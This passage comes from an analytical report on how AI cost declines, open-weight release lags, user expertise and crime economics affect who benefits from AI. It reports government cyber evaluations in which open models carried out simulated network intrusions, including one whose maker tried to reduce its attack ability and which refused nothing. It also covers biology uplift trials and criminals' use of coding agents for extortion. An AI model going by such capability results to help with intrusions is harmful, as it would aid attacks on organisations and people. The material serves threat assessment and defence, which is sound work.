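| 3 | $455 | 2,197 |
| 4 | $35 | 28,561 |

Someone with $100 can afford the task after about 3.6 years. If the task only needs to be done once, as with finding a proof or repairing a program, that person then gets the same result the millionaire got. But the millionaire's budget also goes further by the same factor, so it still buys 10,000 times as much as $100 does.

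A difference in money therefore becomes a delay. If one user's budget is *R* times another's, the user with the smaller budget can afford the same task log *R* / log 13 years later. That is about 11 months for a tenfold difference and 1.8 years for a hundredfold one. A ten-thousandfold difference only doubles the hundredfold delay, to about 3.6 years.

The delay grows if the leader keeps spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a leader's spending on its hardest tasks also rose fourfold a year, a user with a constant budget would fall about six and a half months further behind each year, even with prices dropping 13-fold annually.

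The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the newest closed models are also quickly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance, and concludes that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to. The argument is sound for customers, who have less reason to download a model if they can get the same result cheaply from OpenAI, but it applies less to people whom OpenAI would turn away.

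The 13-fold figure is an average. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for something new, until competitors arrive. If the rate slows smoothly between those two points, the million-dollar task would cost around $30,000 after a year and less than $5,000 after two, so small users would get most of the benefit early.

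The result also depends on the test. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) vary even more, from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Two readers' comments under the Epoch AI article raise good objections. One is that AI companies are losing money, so part of the fall may be a subsidy from investors that could end. The other is that a test score leaves out the costs of retries, checking and the person who signs off the work, which probably fall more slowly. If so, a small firm's total costs will fall more slowly than token prices, because the firm still has to pay someone to check the output.

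### How long before anyone can download an equivalent

Small users can get a model before they can afford to train one, because other developers give theirs away. How quickly they catch up then depends on the release lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

The most careful measurements are for computer security. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with a series of older closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest tasks were ones a data analyst might manage, and the hardest needed a security expert. AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step simulated corporate network that an early Claude Mythos had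 beaten, with up to 100 million tokens per run. It then matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results and compared their release dates.

GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on the network. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. The gap had narrowed since AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, which found lags of six to ten months.

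The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents. (The $85 is far less than the $12,500 per attempt reported for the early Mythos on the same network. That figure comes to $125 for every million tokens, and it probably ignores the discount that providers give when an agent rereads text it has already processed.)

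The next big open-weight release was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assessed it together that same month, before the weights were released. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which gives a model a known weakness and measures whether it can build a complete working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Converting that large gap into a lag in months would require knowing when the American models passed 32%.

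By autumn Moonshot had an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. On the smallest, which has antivirus software on every machine, Kimi completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). On a harder version of that network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither could take over the most difficult network, which two newer OpenAI models had already beaten.

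| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 32-step network | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new networks | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 months to hosted access, 5 to the weights |

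It is safer to conclude that the two models are in roughly the same class. Three successes against two is no reason to think Kimi is the better attacker, because three out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. AISI says only that the gap "has broadly held".

The result is still striking because Moonshot had tried to prevent it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights. Yet AISI met no refusals and did not need to modify the model. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker with Kimi's success rate on the smallest network would pay about $140 per success.

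### What a release lag leaves out

Nobody was defending these networks, so the results provide little evidence about a company whose security staff would notice the intruder and respond. The results also cover only computer security, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

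The lag is measured from a closed model's release, but a developer can use its model in-house before releasing it. An open-weight model that is five months behind Mythos 5 is therefore more than five months behind what Anthropic's own staff can use.

The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If closed models improve twice as fast as before, a five-month lag covers twice as much improvement. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in ability it has ever recorded, and it warned in July that open models might not repeat them on the same schedule. Judging by Kimi K3.1 Pro, open models did repeat them on that schedule. A defender who had counted on a five-month lead would have kept it, but would still be facing much more capable attackers than a year earlier.

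Anthropic never offered Mythos 5 to most people, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may well have been their first chance to use hacking ability of this level without a filter. The lag measures how long the few users given access have that ability to themselves, not what criminals do once they get it.

### Downloading a model and being able to run it

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but almost nobody can run it at home. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Holding them would take 35 H100s, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token, but the rest still have to be in memory in case the next token needs them. The chips also need memory for the text they are processing. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips).

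These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so 64 of them cost well over a million dollars, not counting electricity or a building to house them. A bank or a government ministry can easily afford that. A small firm or a private person generally can't, so a copy of the weights is of little use to them.

Renting 64 chips at $2 an hour each costs $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million for a year. A small firm that needs the model for one afternoon can therefore run it for several hundred dollars, if someone there knows how to set it up across 64 chips.

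Most users don't need to know how to run an open-weight model themselves. Hosting companies load the models onto their own chips and charge by the token. Because many customers share the same machines, each pays only a small share of the cost, so the hardware requirement hardly matters to an ordinary user with a credit card. AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro through such a service, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026).

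Relying on a hosting company matters more to someone who wants privacy or expects a refusal. The host can read what its customers send, keep records and close accounts, so it gains some of the control that the developer gave up. That control is weaker because customers can move to another host. A government that wanted to cut off Kimi K3 would have to stop every company with 64 spare accelerators from hosting it, including companies abroad.

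People who can't trust any host have to use a model that fits on their own machine. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less on several general tests, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. But most of those tests consist of short questions and have a maximum score, and small models catch up soonest on tests of that kind.

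## Does AI help novices more than experts?

Two people with the same model and budget can get very different results if one knows more about the job. AI can narrow that gap by supplying knowledge the less expert person lacks, but it can also widen it, because somebody still has to choose a problem worth solving, notice when the model is wrong and act on the answer. Researchers have found both effects. Which effect is larger seems to depend mostly on how much of the job the model can do reliably.

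### When AI replaces skill and when it rewards it

Suppose two freelancers sell small programs. A program succeeds only if customers want it and it works. The experienced freelancer picks an idea customers want 90% of the time and gets it to work 80% of the time, so 72% of her programs succeed. The novice's rates are 50% and 30%, so 15% of his succeed. Then both get an AI model that writes the code.

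| | Experienced freelancer's success rate | Novice's success rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72% | 15% | 57 points |
| AI code works 95% of the time | 86% | 48% | 38 points |
| AI code works 40% of the time, and only the experienced freelancer can fix it | 86% | 20% | 66 points |

A reliable model narrows the gap between the two freelancers by a third, because they then differ only in their choice of ideas. An unreliable model widens the gap, because the experienced freelancer repairs nearly all the faulty code, while the novice sells it without noticing the faults.

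AI can also widen the absolute gap between the two freelancers by speeding up their work. If reliable agents let each of them attempt ten programs a month instead of one, she succeeds at about 8.6 and he succeeds at 4.8. His share of their combined successes rises from 17% before AI to 36%, but he goes from about half a program a month behind her to almost four.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) finds a related result for a whole economy. In the model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable people. An AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable most, because it solves their hard problems without competing for their jobs. An AI that works autonomously mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can hand it the routine work.

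The effect on everyone else depends on how capable the autonomous AI is. If its knowledge is about that of a routine worker, the least knowledgeable people end up worse off because they have to compete with it and the best human experts spend their time supporting AI-run work instead of helping them. If its knowledge matches an expert's, the least knowledgeable people gain too, because they can get its help with hard problems. The model assumes that every firm has the same AI and that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so it leaves out the budget differences that matter in a contest.

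### Early trials of AI that gives advice

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant. Productivity rose 15% on average, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), but most of the gain went to less experienced and less skilled workers. The most experienced workers gained less, and the quality of their work sometimes fell.

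The researchers' analysis of the conversations suggests that the assistant helped less skilled workers more because its recommendations led them to communicate more like highly skilled ones (*Empowering Business Transformation*, 2023). Workers seem to have learned some of this, because when the assistant went offline, those who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026).

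Noy and Zhang found a similar pattern in professional writing in 2023, when ChatGPT raised productivity and narrowed the gap between workers. In *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, with or without an AI assistant. The more educated participants outperformed the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations without the assistant and by 0.139 with it, about a quarter as much. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service that also fits the pattern. The assistant led to shorter chats and higher customer ratings overall, but there were signs that it disrupted the work of top performers.

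In these jobs, good work resembles earlier good work, such as thousands of past replies to customers, so a model can learn what skilled workers do and offer it to everyone else. In an experiment with 758 consultants, GPT-4 improved the work of below-average performers by 43% and that of above-average ones by 17%, according to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an anonymous explainer. But weaker workers benefit less when the model's advice may be wrong or unsuitable. On a task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't.

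In a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random group a business assistant that used GPT-4. Their paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. However, businesses that were already weak did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while strong ones may have done over 15% better. Weak and strong businesses asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they chose to carry out.

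The evidence on programmers from before agents became common is contradictory. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm found an average gain of 26%, mostly among juniors. Daniotti and colleagues instead found that only experienced programmers became more productive, although beginners used AI for 37% of their code and experienced programmers for 27%. Part of the explanation may be that juniors at those large firms work on tasks that somebody else has chosen and will probably review.

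### Has the pattern held with agents?

An AI agent carries out tasks as well as giving advice, so its user spends less time doing the work and more time directing and checking it. In the most famous trial, run by METR in early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% more productive, but they took 19% longer.

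That trial is now weak evidence that AI doesn't help experts, though it is sometimes cited for that claim. The developers already knew their own projects very well, which left little for a model to add, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that the agent had limited abilities and that the developers used it interactively. METR has struggled to repeat the comparison because so many developers now refuse to work without AI. The trial also included no novices, so it can't show whether novices or experts gain more.

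Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people and newer models. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model rated how well the user seemed to understand the task, based on each session's transcript. "Verified success" means the session achieved its aim and left hard evidence, such as passing tests.

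| Outcome of session | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned with no code written, after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent typically took 12 actions in response to an instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice.

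These figures don't show that the agent widened the gap between novices and experts, although *Who the Agent Rewards* concludes that it did. Anthropic has no record of what the same people could have done without the agent. If novices would have succeeded 1% of the time and experts 25%, the agent would have narrowed the gap from 24 percentage points to 18, even though experts still succeed twice as often. Users also get a lower expertise rating when the agent keeps correcting them, so some may look like novices because their session went badly.

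The agent appears to have made programming skill much less important, while knowledge of the subject still matters a great deal. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce, and its classifier counts that accountant as an expert. Most of the benefit of knowing the subject comes from a working grasp of it, and deep mastery adds only a little.

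Senior people may also be quicker to adopt agents. When Microsoft introduced command-line coding agents in early 2026, its most junior engineers had 13–14% lower odds of trying one than mid-level engineers, and one senior grade had about 22% higher odds, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). A developer there doubted that juniors, who "don't know what they don't know", could use the tools as effectively. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) describes a study of 78 workers at the trading company IG Group, which found that AI made unfamiliar tasks easier to attempt but did not bring people up to specialists' level.

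The early pattern has therefore held for AI that gives good answers to well-defined questions, but researchers have not established it for agents. The limited evidence suggests that agents reduce the value of knowing how to carry out a task and benefit people who know what they want done. No large randomised trial has yet compared novices and experts using the agents of late 2026.

### When the agent needs no help

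If an agent can finish a task alone, the user's skill at that task stops mattering, and a novice's involvement can make the result worse. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

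Choosing the task is harder to delegate to AI. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, then asked them what the laboratory should do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and a one-sentence hint often revealed that they had the necessary knowledge, so someone who can supply that hint still adds a lot. The test probably understates the agents' judgement somewhat, because other next steps may also have been reasonable.

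As agents improve, more of the advantage could go to people who can direct many of them at once. AEI, an American think tank, notes that this requires clear writing, delegation and quality control, skills that already correlate with education and income. It also says agents might instead give everybody a team of experts. Trials of AI assistants can't show which is more likely. Lichtinger argues in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that they mostly measure workers who get help from AI. They provide less evidence about AI that replaces workers, who could include junior employees whose work it had improved.

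### Can information alone make a novice dangerous?

Some abilities are so dangerous that it matters whether novices can acquire them at all. Biology is the main example, because the same laboratory skills can be used for medicine or weapons. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). If most people can't do such work mainly because they lack information, a model like o3 should help them a great deal.

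*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do biology in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI, but nobody received technical instruction from a person.

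Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without AI (6.6%) completed it. A difference that small could easily arise by chance.

One reason for the null result is that so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and 47 biosecurity and virology experts. The forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, also far too high. With a true success rate as low as the internet group's, the trial had little chance of detecting even a substantial benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, about nine people in the AI group would have finished instead of five, and a trial of this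 size would have detected that effect only about 36% of the time.

Other measurements point to a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant in the full group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. So AI might have made little difference or even somewhat lowered their chances of success, but it probably didn't triple them.

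The models' answers were part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, even on work that needed no manual skill. Novices have trouble spotting such errors and may not know what to ask next. The participants who used AI most did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. Manual skill probably mattered as well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from written instructions.

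Newer models might help novices more than those in the trial did, because hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also found that recent progress has come mainly on difficult tasks, while many older test questions no longer distinguish between models. In December, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described that model as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier models, which were themselves much newer than those in the trial.

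The trial is therefore good evidence that a model's high score on a biology test didn't mean it could give beginners much practical help in mid-2025. It doesn't show how much late-2026 models could help the same people, or people with more training. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and starting to design studies of experts. Even a clear success would have fallen well short of showing that a novice could make a weapon, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks.

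### Raising the floor and raising the ceiling

AI can bring novices up to ordinary competence, and it can let experts do something that nobody could do before. Most of the trials above measure the first effect, because it is much easier to test whether a beginner can do a known job than whether a specialist can make a discovery.

Raising the skill of novices increases the number of people who can do a task. If 100,000 people want to do something and 1% of them can, 1,000 might do it. If AI raises that share to 5%, 5,000 might, even if the most skilled are no better than before. This matters most when people act separately and modest skill is enough, as in disputing a bill or building a simple website. It favours individuals and small firms that couldn't afford a specialist, and criminals who lack technical training.

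Improving the performance of top experts matters when the best performer takes most of the reward, or when one success can do enormous good or harm. Examples include discovering a drug, designing a weapon and finding a software flaw that everybody else has missed. This favours AI developers, large companies and governments, which already employ experts and can act on their findings. It also favours the most skilled criminal groups. A small team of specialists can benefit too if it has a good problem to work on and enough compute.

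An AI capability that at first helps only experts can reach novices a few years later, as prices fall and open-weight models catch up. Novices benefit most on tasks a model can complete alone. They benefit less on tasks that require them to recognise a bad answer or have laboratory experience, because cheaper access to a model doesn't provide those skills.

Novices may also lose their new competence when they lose access to AI. When Cruces and colleagues gave their participants a follow-up exercise without AI, the education gap was still there. Shen and Tamkin (2026) warn in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that novices who rely heavily on AI for unfamiliar tasks may fail to develop the skills they need to supervise it. The support workers who stayed faster during outages show that this isn't inevitable. But if a provider cuts off a hosted model, an expert may only slow down, while a novice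 who never learned the job may be unable to do it.

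## Do criminals gain more than the people they attack?

A novice who can't tell when a model is wrong does badly at work where each mistake has serious consequences, but many criminals can tolerate frequent mistakes. If 98 out of 100 attempts at a crime fail, the two that succeed may make up for the time and money spent on all of them. So an AI model that is often wrong can still be useful for crime, provided each attempt requires little of either.

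### Cheaper attempts make smaller victims worth attacking

A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack when the expected takings exceed the cost. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a target is worth attacking only if it would pay more than *c*/*p*.

Suppose a gang breaks into computer systems and demands a ransom. Each attempt costs $1,000 in skilled labor and 2% of attempts succeed, so the gang needs victims who will pay at least $50,000 to break even. If AI takes over most of the work and cuts the cost to $20 per attempt, with the same success rate, anyone who would pay more than $1,000 becomes worth attacking.

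| Target | Loss if the attack succeeds | Gang's expected profit at $1,000 per attempt | Gang's expected profit at $20 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large manufacturer | $500,000 | $9,000 | $9,980 |
| Dental practice | $5,000 | −$900 | $80 |
| Household | $2,000 | −$960 | $20 |
| Student | $500 | −$990 | −$10 |

The manufacturer was already worth attacking, and the gang's profit from it rises by only 11%. The dental practice and the household used to be safe because nobody could make money by attacking them, but now they are worth attacking too.

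Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that many companies with old software, few security staff and slow updates have stayed safe because there are far more of them than trained criminals. Criminals have left most of these "trailing-edge organisations" alone, so spending little on security has been a fairly reasonable gamble. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make that gamble a bad one, because each attack will need less skilled work, more people will be able to attack, and investigators will find fewer of the personal habits and reused tools that help them identify a culprit.

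The cost of collecting the money and hiding where it came from won't fall as fast. If that takes $1,000 of every successful theft, the smallest worthwhile target in the example rises from $1,000 to $2,000, and the gang only breaks even on the household. Modest precautions also help. If the dental practice cuts the gang's success rate from 2% to 0.3%, the expected takings are $15, less than the $20 cost. But if the cost per attempt fell to $2, the practice would need to cut the success rate further.

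Victims can also lose far more than criminals gain. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment to release them. According to Murphy and Stone, it caused more than $4 billion in economic losses but brought in only about $250,000, so victims lost roughly $16,000 for every dollar they paid. (The US government attributed WannaCry to North Korea, whose motive is still unclear.) A rise in attacks could therefore do a lot of damage without making criminals much richer.

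### What happens when both sides do more

The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to study invasions. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the balance changes when both sides put in more effort, which is roughly what happens when both get the same cheap AI.

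They give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless because invaders can go around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as effective.

Their model of software works in a similar way. A program contains *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. An attacker who makes an effort of *A* finds *A* flaws, up to the maximum of *N*. The defender makes an effort of *D* and repairs every flaw it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is then

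min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender has missed any one of them. For a program with ten flaws, equal effort gives these results:

| Effort by each side | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides put more effort into finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones, but the defender benefits later, once it has found nearly all of them. In the contest formula used for lawsuits and board games, by contrast, the outcome depends only on the ratio of the two sides' budgets.

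The model leaves out flaws added later, although real programs change all the time. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cyber conflict, expects AI to leave defenders with more products to protect and to make those products more complicated. He also argues in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that finding ways to shift the balance towards defence is more useful than working out which side it favours.

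Another assumption is that the two sides search independently. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that people using highly optimised tools may find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. If both sides make an effort of 5 and find the same five flaws, the attacker has none left to use. This is one of the better arguments for open access, because a defender who can run the attacker's model has a good chance of finding the same flaws. Runs of the same model vary, though, so the overlap won't be complete.

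Real software seems to be at different points on this curve. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes what happened after Anthropic gave selected companies Claude Mythos Preview to search their own code. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Part of the increase probably came from higher spending on the search, but much of that software still had plenty of flaws to find. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. That fits the idea that a program's flaws can run out, or at least those that current models can detect.

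Defenders reach the later, safer part of the curve only if their effort keeps up with the attacker's. If the attacker's effort rises from 1 to 10 and the defender's stays at 1, the attacker ends up with nine usable flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave the study of attacks that deceive people to future work, and their result may not apply to those attacks. A company can fix a program once and send the fix to every user, but nobody can send out a fix for people's willingness to trust a caller. Defenders may fare worse in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even with a very good AI model of proteins, defenders may not easily find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker model.

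### A repair protects only the computers that have it

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to check that the flaw is real, then write and publish a fix, and every user has to install it.

AI has made it cheap to search software for security flaws. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) examines one of Anthropic's searches, in which a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most about $400 to $800. But not every finding is a real security flaw. When Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the Firefox web browser, it sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and 22 of them were genuine vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that if an expert needs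 between half an hour and two hours per report, checking 112 reports costs between $5,600 and $56,000, so checking can cost as much as searching, or more.

Mozilla, which has paid staff and good testing systems, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers who fix bugs in the evenings and on weekends. With cheap AI, these volunteers receive more bug reports but have no more time to handle them, so companies that rely on their code may wait longer for repairs.

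Installing updates often takes even longer. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Microsoft had published a fix two months before WannaCry began. In March 2017, the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used. Its staff updated most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed at the end of July. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its updates and keep a proper list of its systems, but it hadn't finished either job.

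A published repair also alerts criminals to the flaw, and Murphy and Stone argue that AI shortens the time they need to take advantage of it. Suppose that time falls from 30 days to 3:

| Day on which a company installs the repair | Days at risk if attacks begin on day 30 | Days at risk if attacks begin on day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 0 | 11 |
| 60 | 30 | 57 |

The fastest company is safe in both cases, but the company that takes two weeks to install repairs goes from safe to exposed without having changed anything. Two weeks is faster than most British businesses promise. Writing repairs faster wouldn't help this company, because it is slow to install the ones it already has.

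Installing security updates quickly can't prevent every attack. Pesoli and colleagues cite a count of 884 flaws that attackers were first known to have used in 2025. For 29% of them, attacks began on or before the day the flaw became public. For the other 71%, users had at least a little time to react. Estimates of the share of break-ins that start with a software flaw range from 20% to 33%, and many of the rest start with stolen passwords or deceptive emails. Criminals choose the easiest reliable route, so making flaws easier to find doesn't produce an equal rise in successful attacks.

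The poorest people are not always at greatest risk. Someone whose phone updates itself benefits from Apple's or Google's security team without doing anything. A medium-sized company that runs its own old software has to update it itself, and some also depend on slow suppliers. After researchers found a serious flaw called Heartbleed in 2014, users of some industrial equipment waited weeks for the manufacturer's update, and those whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got one.

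Companies could wait until they are attacked and then spend more, as many have in the past. Murphy and Stone think this will work badly if a lot of companies need help at once, because security specialists are already scarce and old systems take months or years to replace. Ollie Whitehouse, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly discovered flaws, according to The Record.

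### What the loss figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) first counted AI-related crime separately in its 2025 figures. The table combines figures from SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and IC3's own brochure.

| Reported to the FBI in 2025 | All online crime | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Just over 1 million | 22,364 | 2% |
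| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Losses to investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Some of that gap probably comes from the type of crime rather than from AI. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses, and it probably costs each victim more than most other online crime does.

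The true AI share is probably higher than 4%, as the FBI acknowledges, because victims often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message. But the $893 million is a poor measure of how much AI *added* to crime, because some of those criminals would have stolen the same money without it. Nobody knows how much fraud there would have been in 2025 if AI had not existed.

Counts of attacks have similar problems. Palmer (2026) reports in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the security company CrowdStrike found AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its count can rise either because criminals use AI more or because analysts get better at recognising it.

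### What criminals have done with AI

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals had used its coding agent to extort money from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services, according to HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware*.

By September 2026 the cases were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also reached an airline's systems that held the records of tens of millions of passengers. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company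 and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

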